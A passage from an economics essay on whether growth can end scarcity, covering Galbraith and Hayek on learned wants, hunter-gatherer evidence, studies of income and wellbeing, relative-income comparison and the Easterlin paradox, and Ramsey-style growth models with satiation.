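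The ten-item measure does seem to capture something real, because its results roughly match how satisfied men and women are with their finances. Plagnol and Easterlin (2008), in *Aspirations, Attainments, and Satisfaction*, used nine surveys from 1978 to 2003 to calculate the average number of goods that Americans wanted but didn't have at each age. Young men lacked more of the goods they wanted than young women did, but after about age 45 women lacked more. In a separate national survey, men were less satisfied with their finances than women until about age 41, and more satisfied afterwards.

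Broader questions avoid the problem of the list. Bain reports that only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average, and that the proportion grew from the 1970s to the 1990s. His link between the increase and cuts in public services is a guess. Half is far from everyone, but no more than 7 percent of people at any stage of life thought they already had a lot of money, so at least two in five wanted it and didn't have it.

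Easterlin also cites the sociologist Lee Rainwater, who studied how much income Americans thought a family needed to get along. Between 1950 and 1986 that amount rose in the same proportion as actual income per head. An earlier estimate, for 1957 to 1971, put the rise at only 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. If the amount rises in proportion to income, growth never brings people closer to having what they think they need. If it rises at the slower rate, an eightfold rise in income raises it only three and a half times, and most people eventually have much more than they think they need.

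The goods that people consider necessary also vary with income. The Pew Research Center (2006) found that Americans with higher incomes were more likely to call household goods and gadgets necessities. People may come to think they need a dishwasher after owning one, but those who already think so are also more likely to buy one.

### Does production create the wants it satisfies?

John Kenneth Galbraith, a Harvard economist, argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that wants keep up with production because production creates them. He thought that people in rich countries acquire many of their wants from advertising and from seeing what their neighbours buy, and that both increase with output. He called this the dependence effect.

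Galbraith attacked the usual case for growth, in which economists justified producing more by pointing to people's unmet wants. He argued that if firms have to create a want before they can satisfy it, the want is not evidence that the goods were urgently needed. He imagined a man whom demons visit each morning and make crave sometimes silk shirts, sometimes kitchenware or orange squash. We might be glad to see him get his shirts, but we would also ask whether fewer demons would be better. Galbraith concluded that the United States should spend less on private goods and more on schools, parks and other public services, which nobody advertised.

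Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 in "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'". He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and wrote that innate wants are "probably confined to food, shelter, and sex." But he argued that this doesn't make the other wants unimportant. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, and people usually acquire a taste for music or literature through education and example. If only the wants a person would have in isolation mattered, almost all of culture would be worthless. Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each firm tries to influence its customers, but so do its competitors, along with friends, teachers and critics.

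Hayek is right on the logic, because the origin of a want does not determine how much satisfying it is worth. Galbraith's argument is stronger for wants that people would rather not have, such as many smokers' desire for cigarettes, because satisfying the want leaves them no better off than if they had never had it. Neither man measured how many purchases satisfy wants like these.

They disagreed about whether learned wants are worth satisfying, but they agreed that people learn to want new goods when they see them, which matters more for whether wants will run out. If so, growth creates some of the demand for its own output, and the $10 million that people name today is a poor guide to what their grandchildren will want. But on Galbraith's account, wants might grow more slowly in a society with less advertising.

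### The hunter-gatherer evidence

Claassen (2009) describes the view, common among economists since Robbins, that scarcity is part of the human condition because people's endless wants must exceed their limited means. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins disputed this at a conference in Chicago in April 1966, where he called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society". He argued that people can satisfy their wants either by producing much or by desiring little, and that hunter-gatherers did so by desiring little.

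Sahlins relied on two sets of observations. Richard Lee recorded the work of the Dobe !Kung in the Kalahari for four weeks in 1964 and found that adults spent around fifteen hours a week getting food. Keynes had expected the working week to take until 2030 to become that short. In Arnhem Land in northern Australia, Frederick McCarthy and Margaret McArthur found that two groups of Aboriginal people spent four or five hours a day on food and then stopped, though they could have gathered more. Sahlins noted that possessions are often a burden to people who move camp, and that observers had seen them treat their belongings carelessly.

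Later work weakened the case. Lee's figure of fifteen hours a week left out making tools, cooking, and collecting water and firewood. When he included them, the total was a little over forty hours. The Australian groups were small, one of them had no children to feed, and the researchers observed them for two weeks or less. David Kaplan's "The Darker Side of the 'Original Affluent Society'" (2000) collected these and other objections, including hunger and high infant mortality. About one !Kung baby in five died in its first year, so it is hard to believe that the parents had the means to satisfy all their wants.

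Critics have also questioned whether the !Kung owned little because they wanted little. A family that moves camp every few weeks has to carry whatever it owns, so carrying a second iron pot is a much greater burden than trading for it. !Kung custom also obliged people to share with anyone who asked, which left little reason to accumulate things. The archaeologist John Yellen found that when !Kung families around Dobe began to settle in the 1970s, they acquired goats, clothing, beads and blankets, and some kept their belongings in locked metal trunks. They may have learned new wants, as Galbraith would have said, or they may have had the wants all along and waited until it was practical to satisfy them.

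### Does wellbeing level off as income rises?

If some people had already reached a limit to their wants, extra income should not benefit them. Researchers have looked for such a limit in surveys of wellbeing, although people may be content and still want a pay rise.

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, seemed to have found a limit to how much income improves emotional wellbeing. They used more than 450,000 answers to an American telephone poll. People's ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising with income. But their emotional wellbeing, which the pollsters measured by asking whether they had felt happy, smiled, worried or been sad for much of the previous day, stopped improving above about $75,000 a year.

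Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good", and collected 1.7 million answers. Wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income at practically the same rate above $80,000 as below it. He suspected that the earlier plateau came from the yes-or-no questions, which gave people who were already answering yes no way to report feeling even better. His sample was not representative of the population, though its incomes closely matched the census.

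The two sides then reanalysed the smartphone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found that wellbeing levelled off near $100,000, but only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people. They suggest that higher incomes do little to relieve misery such as heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression. Wellbeing kept rising at about the same rate for people in the middle of the range, and rose faster above $100,000 among the happiest. The yes-or-no questions in Kahneman and Deaton's poll had measured unhappiness well but could not distinguish degrees of happiness.

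A line that rises with the logarithm of income has a simple formula:

wellbeing = *a* + *b* × ln(income)

An extra dollar adds about *b* divided by income to utility. That amount shrinks as income grows but never reaches zero, so there is no point of satiation. Equal percentage increases in income bring equal gains, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000.

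The gains in happiness are small. Killingsworth and colleagues report that median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000, or about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. An extra $10,000 a year would add 0.7 points for someone earning $20,000 and less than 0.1 for someone earning $200,000. If the trend continued above $250,000, another five points would take an income of $4.2 million, and five more would take $69 million. The trend must eventually flatten, since nobody can score above 100.

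Research on the very rich has not yet found a point at which satisfaction stops rising with wealth. In 2024 Killingsworth compared surveys of people worth millions of dollars or more with his earlier data and reported that they were considerably more satisfied with their lives than people earning over $500,000 a year. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was almost three times as large as the gap between people on middle and low incomes. However, the data came from separate surveys and measured life satisfaction, which Kahneman and Deaton had never claimed levels off. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* estimates that, worldwide, a given percentage rise in income improves well-being most at around $665 a year, and by less at higher incomes, but never stops improving it.

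Most of this research compares people with different incomes, so it can't rule out that cheerful people earn more. Lotteries avoid this problem because chance decides who wins how much. Among 3,362 Swedish lottery players, each $100,000 won after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations. If the winners' aspirations had caught up with their wealth, this small effect should have faded over the years, but there was no sign that it did.

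A lottery winner, however, gets richer while her neighbours do not. Some of her satisfaction may come from having more than they do, and that part would disappear if everyone won. Easterlin is best known for reporting that average happiness in a country does not rise with national income over the long run.

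## How far do people want things relative to what others have?

Easterlin suggested an explanation for his finding: people judge their incomes against the incomes around them, so a rise that everyone shares leaves them about as satisfied as before. On this view, much of what people want from money is relative, meaning that satisfying the want depends on how much they have compared with others. Keynes had left such wants out of his forecast.

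The idea is much older than either man. Imas finds it in Augustine, Hobbes and Rousseau, who contrasted the instinct for self-preservation with the need to be thought superior. Thorstein Veblen gave it an economic form in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He argued that strangers can't see how much a family owns, so the family has to show them by buying conspicuously expensive things and conspicuously not working. Each class copies the one above it, and a display loses its effect once many people can afford it.

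In 1949 the Harvard economist James Duesenberry argued that the share of income a family saves depends on its place in the income distribution. This would explain why rich American households saved a larger share of their incomes than poor ones, yet the country as a whole had not saved a larger share as it grew richer. On his account, a family in the middle spends most of its money keeping up with what it sees others buy. If everyone's income doubles, the family is still in the middle, so it saves the same share. Milton Friedman later explained the same facts without any comparison between families. He argued that many people with high incomes in a given year are having an unusually good year and save the extra. Most economists preferred Friedman's account and paid little attention to Duesenberry's for some decades.

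### Positional goods and spending races

Fred Hirsch, a financial journalist who became a professor at Warwick, asked how people's comparisons with others would affect growth. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he divided the economy into a material part, where output can keep rising, and a positional part, where it can't. People value positional goods for the rank or exclusive access they give, so not everyone can have them. Hirsch's examples included senior jobs and places that crowding spoils, such as a cottage in a quiet valley. Growth makes everyone who competes for these goods richer without increasing the number available.

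Suppose a firm has ten good jobs and a hundred applicants, ten of whom have degrees. If all hundred get degrees, the firm may start asking for a master's. Ninety people still miss out, and they have spent three more years studying, though they may have learned something worth knowing.

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, studied the spending that competition for status produces. An early example is medieval San Gimignano, in Tuscany, where leading families built about eighty towers, mainly to show their power. A family that doubled the height of its tower gained standing relative to its neighbours. If every family had done the same, the ranking would not have changed, but the town would have paid for at least twice as much stone.

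Frank's main modern example is housing near good schools. A couple who work longer hours to afford a house in a better school district can get their child into a better school, but if every couple does this, house prices rise and the children end up in the same schools as before. Frank also thought that spending spreads downwards. When the richest families build bigger houses, families just below them revise their idea of a suitable house, and so on down to people who never see a mansion. He pointed out that the median new American house grew from about 1,600 square feet in 1980 to more than 2,100 in 2001, faster than the median family's income grew. Cheaper mortgages could explain some of the increase in size.

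Comparison distorts what people buy only if it is stronger for some things than for others. If people compared their free time as keenly as their houses, the pressure to work less would offset the pressure to earn more, and nobody would have a reason to trade free time for housing or the reverse. Frank's argument therefore depends on evidence that houses and cars are more positional than leisure.

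### Rank, exclusivity and the common standard

One person's wants can depend on another's possessions for several reasons, and they have different implications for scarcity.

A sprinter who wants to win wants to finish ahead of the other runners. Better shoes for everyone don't create more winners, because only one runner can finish first, however fast they all run.

A collector may want a print because other people can't have it. But artists can make as many different prints as they like, so in principle everyone could own one that nobody else has.

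A villager with no wish to outdo her neighbours may still need a car because the local shop closed after they began driving to a supermarket. Adam Smith described a similar want in 1776, when he observed that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but that a day-labourer of his own time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Everybody can have a linen shirt at once, so growth can satisfy this sort of want for all, though it also keeps raising the standard that people have to meet.

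### A model of comparison

Let *c* be a person's own consumption and *C* the average consumption of the people she compares herself with. A simple model of her satisfaction is

satisfaction = ln(*c*) − *k* × ln(*C*)

The number *k* measures how much comparison with others matters to her. If *k* is 0, she ignores what others have. If *k* is 1, she cares only about the ratio of her consumption to theirs, because ln(*c*) − ln(*C*) equals ln(*c*/*C*).

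Now let everyone's consumption grow eightfold, the top of Keynes's range. Her own consumption adds ln 8 to her satisfaction, and everyone else's takes away *k* × ln 8, so she gains (1 − *k*) × ln 8. Since ln 8 is about 2.08, the results are:

| *k* | Gain in satisfaction | Growth that would give the same gain if nobody compared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 0 | none |

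With *k* at 1, a century of growth leaves her exactly as satisfied as her great-grandmother, but she still wants more. An extra unit of consumption adds 1/*c* to her satisfaction whatever *k* is, because her own spending barely moves the average. If she alone became eight times richer, she would gain the full 2.08. Everyone in such a population has a good reason to want a larger income, which fully satisfies the economist's assumption of non-satiation, but no one becomes more content when all incomes rise together.

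In this version of the model, comparison doesn't make anyone work harder, since the value of an extra unit doesn't depend on *C*. A small change alters that. In the gardener's case, with *g* and *f* both at 2, an extra unit was worth 1/*c*². Suppose that other people's spending raises its value to *C*^*k*/*c*², perhaps because her old coat looks shabby beside their new ones. She works until the gain from another hour equals its burden:

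*w* × *C*^*k* / *c*² = *h*²

If everyone earns the same wage and makes the same choice, *c* and *C* both equal *wh*, and her hours are

*h* = *w*^(−(1 − *k*)/(4 − *k*))

When she ignored other people's spending, an eightfold wage rise cut her week from 48 hours to 29. With *k* at 0.5 it cuts her week only to 36 hours, and with *k* at 1 she still works 48. In that last case she and her neighbours would all be better off if they agreed to work less, but none of them gains by doing so alone. Strong comparison could therefore explain why hours fell so much less than Keynes expected, even if nobody enjoys the extra goods, but that depends on how large *k* is.

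### Choosing between worlds

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with identical prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 and others would earn $25,000; in the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mansion on the Wrong Side of Town*, 48 percent chose the poorer world, where they would earn more than others.

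These answers can be used to estimate *k* in the model. Moving to the richer world doubles a person's own income, which adds ln 2 to their utility, and multiplies everyone else's by eight, which subtracts *k* × ln 8, or three times *k* × ln 2. These effects cancel when *k* is one third. About half the respondents therefore had a *k* above one third and about half below it. For someone whose *k* is one third, an eightfold rise in all incomes would still bring two thirds of the gain it would bring if people didn't compare their incomes with others'.

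Answers varied a great deal with the subject. When asked about weeks of vacation, 85 percent chose to have more, even if others had more still. Hemenway suspected that people judge visible things such as cars by comparison and hardly compare things like clothespins at all. In a survey of a random sample of Swedes, quoted in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found that income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were not. In an earlier survey, also quoted there, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found that houses and cars were more positional than vacations and insurance, but that comparison mattered considerably even for those. So Frank's condition seems to hold. People compare goods more than free time, which would push them towards working too much.

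All these choices were imaginary, and it is hard to picture a world where everyone else earns twice as much and houses cost no more. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers design the survey and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show that they care about real income. Millions of people, for example, have left countries where they ranked fairly high for richer ones where they started near the bottom, though some of them still compare themselves with the people back home.

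### Neighbours, colleagues and strangers

Erzo Luttmer's 2005 paper "Neighbors as Negatives" used survey data to study whether people's happiness depends on what their neighbours earn. It matched American survey answers from 1987–88 and 1992–94 with average earnings in each person's area, typically a place of more than 100,000 people. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income, which puts *k* close to 1. Because the survey had questioned the same people twice, Luttmer could check that the result wasn't caused by unhappy people moving to rich areas.

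The result depends on what counts as a neighbour. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) used Gallup surveys and found that Americans had higher wellbeing when others in their ZIP code were richer, but lower wellbeing when others across their metropolitan area were richer. The paper lists several ways in which other people's incomes might matter: rich neighbours pay for better parks and schools, they raise the cost of living, and their success may suggest that one's own income will rise. Envy or its opposite accounts only for the effect that remains. A good part of Luttmer's estimate may therefore reflect expensive housing.

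The Dutch Postcode Lottery offers cleaner evidence, because chance decides whose neighbours get richer. Each week it picks a postal code at random and gives cash and a new BMW to the people there who bought tickets. *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) compared households in and around the winning codes with households elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by the economist Blattman, found that having a next-door neighbour win raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by nearly 7 percentage points and lowered the average age of its main car by half a year. Most of those who won a BMW had got rid of it within six months.

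The neighbours do not seem to have been any less happy, but they still bought cars. Perhaps the newer cars made them content again, or perhaps seeing a BMW in the street made them think about cars without making them envious. Either way, one household's good fortune created wants among its neighbours, as Galbraith would have expected, but the study gives no evidence that unevenly shared growth makes people miserable.

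Pay at work seems to matter more. In 2008 the Sacramento Bee, a California newspaper, put the salaries of all state employees on a searchable website. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) e-mailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the site, then surveyed all staff a few days later. The e-mail raised the share who had used the site from 19 percent to nearly half. On one campus, where the survey asked what people had looked up, 87 percent of the new users had checked the pay of colleagues in their own department.

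The main results come from 6,411 people. Among those paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the e-mail lowered satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who were very likely to look for another job by 4.3 percentage points, making it a fifth higher than among similar people who got no e-mail. These averages include many people who never looked at the site, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The effects were concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and rank mattered more than the size of the gap in pay. The e-mail did not make people above the median more satisfied.

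Self-interest alone would have produced the opposite pattern. A clerk who cares only about her own future pay should be glad to learn that her colleagues earn more, because it suggests the university can afford to give her a raise. But the satisfaction measure included a question about whether pay was fair, and people can resent unfair pay without wanting to outrank anyone. Also, only about one in five employees answered the survey, though the e-mail reduced the response rate by about the same amount among high and low earners.

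Norwegian tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so people could look up what their neighbours and relatives earned. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the change widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent, even though it did not itself alter anyone's income. The gaps may have widened because people compared themselves more accurately, or because others began treating them according to what they earned.

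None of these studies separates the desire for rank from the desire for things that others lack. Imas and Madarász (2024) tested the second desire directly in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. They offered people a product and told some of them that a randomly chosen group would have no chance to get it. Imas reports that this roughly doubled what people were willing to pay for the same product. Buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off, and the random exclusion carried no information about quality. In auctions, people bid substantially more when the experimenters had barred others at random. Excluding bidders raised expected revenue by more than adding competitors did, contrary to what an auctioneer would normally expect.

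That is good evidence that the motive exists, but it doesn't show how much of ordinary spending the motive accounts for, since few shoppers know how many people the shop has turned away. Imas argues that the motive becomes more important as people get richer, because a desire to have what others lack is hard to satiate, but an experiment with one product at one moment can't establish that.

### The Easterlin paradox

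In 1974 Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans on average had not become clearly happier between 1946 and 1970, although the country had grown much richer. He used Duesenberry's idea to resolve this, which is now called the Easterlin paradox. In the model, a difference in income between two people in the same country has its full effect on their satisfaction, while a rise in everyone's income has only (1 − *k*) of that effect. If happiness doesn't rise at all over time, *k* must be about 1.

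In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin's findings. With data on many more countries than he had in 1974, they found that people in rich countries were considerably more satisfied than people in poor ones. The relation between satisfaction and the logarithm of income was about as steep between countries as within them, which implies a *k* near 0. They also found that satisfaction had generally risen in countries that grew. Japan had been a famous example of growth without a rise in happiness, but the Japanese survey had changed its questions several times, and after allowing for this they found that satisfaction had risen there too. They agreed that Americans had not become happier.

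Easterlin replied that his claim was about long periods. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers in booms, so a study of a few years will find it moving with income even if the long-run trend is flat. He and his colleagues argued that the contrary results depended heavily on the formerly communist countries, where both income and satisfaction had collapsed and then recovered. In data covering ten years or more, they found that happiness did not rise faster in countries whose economies grew faster. Their most striking case was China, where consumption per head roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2010 but people did not become more satisfied. But China also dismantled much of its system of secure jobs and welfare in those years, which could have cancelled the benefit of growth even if people did not compare themselves with others.

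The trend they were looking for would be hard to see. Going by the small gains that Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers found, even if *k* were 0, a survey would have to detect a rise of about one point in 100 over a generation of steady growth, through wars, epidemics and changes in the questionnaire. The American evidence is also weaker than it looks because the typical family received much less of the growth than the national average implies.

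Evidence from within poor countries also suggests that people don't want things only relative to what others have. *Beggars do not Envy Millionaires* reports correlations between social or economic position and wellbeing of 0.10 to 0.36 in studies of developing countries, compared with 0.06 to 0.15 in most other research within single countries. If only rank mattered, being near the top should help as much in a rich country as in a poor one. The stronger link in poor countries suggests that money there also meets needs people have regardless of what others own. Not every study finds this pattern, however.

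Since Easterlin's death in December 2024, the debate has shifted towards what people's answers mean. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik proposed in 2025 that people reinterpret the scale as life improves. A woman who rated her life 7 out of 10 in both 1960 and 1990 may have had a much better life in mind the second time. Using old American surveys that also asked people to rate their lives in the past, Prati and Senik corrected for this shift and found that American wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. The correction relies on memory, and people may remember their past as worse than it was. Uncorrected answers from the United States still fit Easterlin's argument. The country fell from 11th place in the World Happiness Report of 2012 to 24th in 2025, while its income per head kept growing. But nearly all the countries at the top of that ranking are rich, as Stevenson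 and Wolfers would expect.

The dispute was still open in 2026. The value of *k* seems most likely to lie between 0 and 1, because exactly 0 is hard to reconcile with the Californian and Norwegian evidence, and 1 with the differences between rich and poor countries. It probably varies from one good to another. If *k* does lie between 0 and 1, growth makes people more satisfied, but by less than they would expect from looking at richer neighbours.

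### Do relative wants make scarcity permanent?

There will always be only one first place, so that kind of scarcity can never end. It is less certain whether this scarcity keeps people working and buying.

Surveys suggest that people want some things, such as vacations and safety, mostly for their own sake, regardless of what others have. If so, growth can satisfy those wants, and a society that cared more about them would spend less on competing for status.

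Whether relative wants make scarcity permanent depends partly on whether people enjoy being ahead or only dislike being behind. In California, learning about colleagues' pay hurt those at the bottom and did not benefit those at the top. If that is typical, equal pay would satisfy everyone, and scarcity would not be permanent. The exclusion experiment suggests that people do enjoy being ahead, since the buyers paid extra for an advantage over people they would never meet. Both motives probably exist, but only the desire to be ahead guarantees that someone's want goes unmet.

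People can also compete in many separate rankings, so nearly everybody can be well above average at something. If everyone is ranked on income alone, the average position is the 50th percentile, whatever happens to production. But if there are *n* unrelated rankings, such as income, chess, singing and gardening, and each person cares only about the one where she does best, she will on average stand *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way up it. That is the 67th percentile with two rankings and the 91st with ten.

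People can create new contests for rank, so its supply isn't fixed in the way the supply of land is. Some of these contests take up a lot of time without using many goods. But new contests may not satisfy everyone. The best gardener in the street may still mind that her sister is rich. Talents also tend to go together, and a ranking is worth little if nobody else respects it.

Governments and customs can change the stakes of a contest, as the !Kung duty to share did. Norway changed its rules in 2014 so that people could see who had looked up their tax records, and searches fell steeply. Frank proposes a tax on consumption that rises with how much a household spends. A family that earned $500,000 and saved $200,000 would pay tax on the other $300,000, at a higher rate than a family that spent $50,000. If all rich families built somewhat smaller houses as a result, the same family would still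 have the largest one, and builders and materials would be available for other uses.

Andrew Kashdan and Daniel Klein objected that luxuries often become ordinary goods. Rich people bought the first mobile phones, and their money helped develop cheap ones. Frank answered that the tax would shift spending from consumption to investment, including research, so innovation need not slow. His answer is reasonable about the amount of research but less so about its direction, since firms develop what they expect customers to buy.

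A tax or a rule of this sort reduces how much people spend on competing without weakening their desire to win. In 1255, for example, the town of San Gimignano forbade private families to build towers higher than the one on the chief magistrate's palace. According to local tradition, the two leading families got around the rule by building their towers in pairs.

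## Does growth theory imply that abundance ends scarcity?

Growth theory does not by itself imply that abundance ends scarcity. Economists use it to explain how much more of most things a town can make, though a town can still have only one tallest tower. In the standard models, output per head can keep doubling forever, so it can eventually reach any level of abundance. Whether people in a model still want more at that level depends on what the economist assumed about their wants.

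The best-known model contains no wants at all. Robert Solow, who later served on the Automation Commission, published it in 1956. A country makes output with capital and labour, consumes part of it and turns the rest into new capital. If it saves a fraction *s* of its output *Y*, and a fraction *d* of its capital *K* wears out each year, then

consumption = (1 − *s*) × *Y*

yearly change in capital = *s* × *Y* − *d* × *K*

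Suppose a country saves 20 percent of its output each year and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. Without better technology, growth stops once capital equals four years' output, because replacing worn-out capital then takes all the saving. If technology raises what each worker can do by 2 percent a year, output per worker grows by 2 percent a year in the long run, and rises eightfold in 105 years.

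This model does not include how much people enjoy what they consume. People save a fifth of their output whether they are hungry or have more food than they want, and output follows the same path in either case. An economist can therefore use the model to predict how much a country will produce, but not whether people will want it.

### Ramsey's Bliss

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, had already built a growth model that included people's wants. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He judged the results of saving by people's enjoyment of consumption minus the burden of their work. He refused to count future generations' enjoyment for less than that of the living, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible".

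A country with more capital can enjoy more, but Ramsey saw that this increase might end. Extra capital might add nothing to income or leisure, or people might already have the greatest enjoyment conceivable and "have no use for more income or leisure." Or enjoyment might keep rising towards a limit without reaching it. He dismissed the idea that it could rise to infinity, because he thought economic causes alone could never provide more than a finite amount. He called the maximum Bliss, whether people could reach it or only approach it.

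Whether people reach Bliss or only approach it matters greatly for scarcity, because people who are still approaching it always want a little more. Modern accounts usually assume that people approach Bliss but never reach it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), for example, extra consumption always adds to well-being, and Bliss is a level that well-being never exceeds.

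Ramsey's rule for saving is that

rate of saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − present enjoyment

Ramsey illustrated his rule with invented figures for a family's utility, which is 3 at £200 a year, 5 at £500, and 8, the level he called Bliss, at £5,000. A family with £500 should live on £200 and save the other £300. Living on £200 leaves it 5 units short of Bliss, and spending an extra pound would add about a sixtieth of a unit, so saving £300 satisfies the rule. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally recommend. The high rate follows from caring equally about all future generations, since they lose a great deal from any delay in reaching Bliss.

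Keynes helped Ramsey with the paper and showed him a simpler way to derive the rule. Two years later Keynes published his own forecast that the economic problem would end. An eightfold rise, the top of his range, would raise a family's income from £625 to the level of Ramsey's Bliss, although Ramsey had chosen his figures only as an illustration.

Ramsey's model leaves out technological progress, apart from inventions that come automatically with more capital. He noted that other inventions might justify more saving by creating new needs and so raising the level of Bliss, but they would also make income easier to earn, which is a reason to save less.

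### When is another unit of output worth nothing?

Later economists made Ramsey's problem the standard way to study the best path for an economy. They usually discount future satisfaction, but discounting doesn't change what the problem implies about scarcity.

Take one unit of output at any moment on the best path. If people consume it, they gain its marginal utility, *u*′(*c*), where *c* is their consumption. If they invest it, they gain a unit of capital. Let *λ* stand for the satisfaction from all the future consumption which that capital makes possible. If *u*′(*c*) were greater than *λ*, people would do better to consume more and invest less, and if it were smaller they would do better to invest more. On the best path, therefore,

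*u*′(*c*) = *λ*

The value of one more unit of output is its marginal utility. As long as this is above zero, people would give something up to have the unit, so output is scarce. Productivity growth can end scarcity only by raising consumption enough to lower marginal utility to zero.

People in Ramsey's model choose their hours by the same rule as the gardener in the discussion of working hours. If marginal utility is zero, they do only the work they don't mind doing.

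Even if wants are satiable, an economy may never satisfy them. *Secular Satiation* (Saint-Paul 2017) adds a satiation point to the standard growth model and keeps technology fixed. If satiation takes more goods than the economy could ever sustain, people never reach it. If the economy could sustain it but people are impatient, they may stop building up capital too soon, leaving goods scarce, unless they start with enough capital to be satiated already. If they are patient, they approach satiation, and the value of additional capital falls to zero.

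### One growth path, three answers

The table shows how three people would value an extra unit of consumption along the same path. Each starts with consumption of 1 and marginal utility of 1. The third person's marginal utility is (6 − *c*)/5 until her consumption reaches her satiation point of 6, and zero afterwards.

| Satisfaction | Marginal utility at *c* = 2 | At *c* = 4 | At *c* = 8 | Satisfaction left to gain beyond *c* = 8 |
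|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln *c* | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | no limit |
| −1/*c* | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| Satiation at *c* = 6 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 0 | none |

With logarithmic satisfaction, eightfold growth leaves goods scarce, and every further doubling adds as much as the last one did.

If satisfaction is −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, it rises from −1 at *c* = 1 towards zero but never reaches it. Eightfold growth covers seven eighths of that distance, so all later growth could add only a seventh as much again. An extra unit of consumption is then worth one sixty-fourth of what it was at the start. Marginal utility is still positive at every income, so the consumer is never satiated, though someone could reasonably call this the end of the economic problem.

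The person with a satiation point has enough once her consumption has risen sixfold, which takes about 90 years at 2 percent annual growth. By year 105 the economy could provide eight units, but she would have no use for two of them.

The machines, technology and growth rate are the same in all three cases, so economists cannot tell from the productivity record which person is most like real people. They cannot easily tell from the early part of the path either. At four times her original consumption, the person heading for satiation values an extra unit more than either of the others do. At five times, she and the person with logarithmic satisfaction both value it at one fifth of its original value, although she is now close to having enough.

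So far consumption has risen eightfold whatever people wanted, but the results change if they choose their own hours. After an eightfold wage rise, the gardener still worked 48 hours a week with utility ln *c*, but only 29 with −1/*c*. If she has a satiation point at 6, she works about 34 hours and consumes 5.7 times as much as before. She stops just short of satiation because the last few goods are worth less to her than the free time she would give up to earn them. If her wage doubled again, her hours would fall to about 18, a far steeper drop than the historical record shows. When goods require even a little unpleasant work, people with satiable wants approach abundance but don't reach it.

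Most growth models use utility functions such as ln *c* or −1/*c*, largely because they are convenient. With −1/*c*, marginal utility falls by about 4 percent whenever consumption rises by 2 percent, at any level of income. This lets a model economy grow forever at a steady rate with a steady interest rate, and both rates have been roughly steady in rich countries over long periods. If people have a satiation point, marginal utility falls by ever larger percentages as they approach it, and the model no longer has a steady growth path. Saint-Paul observes that growth theory generally ignores satiation. In 2012 the economist Robert Gordon listed six "headwinds" that would slow American growth, and none of them came from consumer demand.

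Economists can therefore prove only conditional statements about scarcity. Growth can end the scarcity of goods if marginal utility reaches zero at a level of consumption the economy can sustain, but not if marginal utility always stays positive. Economists who use ln *c* as the utility function assume that people are never satiated, and those who include a satiation point assume that people can be, so neither model is evidence about whether scarcity will end. To choose between these assumptions, economists need evidence about people, such as hours of work or surveys of how much people want, and that evidence covers only incomes that people have actually had.

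### Would anyone go on inventing?

The three cases also assume technological progress, but research takes time, and people may not do it if they hardly want the results. Funk's *Economic Possibilities for the Grandchildren of John Maynard Keynes* (1996) proved in a simple model that growth can last only if some needs are insatiable or if doing a little research is hardly a burden.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters how much free time a small amount of research takes. Suppose satisfaction is −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, and a better method would raise consumption by 10 percent. The method adds 1/(11*c*) to satisfaction each year, which is one eleventh of a unit when consumption is 1 and one eighty-eighth when it is 8. If even the smallest useful research team must give up free time worth one hundredth of a unit a year, research stops being worthwhile when consumption is about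 nine times its original level. If someone can make progress in a few idle minutes, a little research will always be worth doing. With logarithmic satisfaction, the same method adds about 0.095 a year at any level of consumption, so the team's research is always worthwhile.

Growth ends in the example even though people are never satiated. They want more goods, but not enough to do the research. Total output might reach Heilbroner's ceiling this way, levelling off while goods are still scarce.

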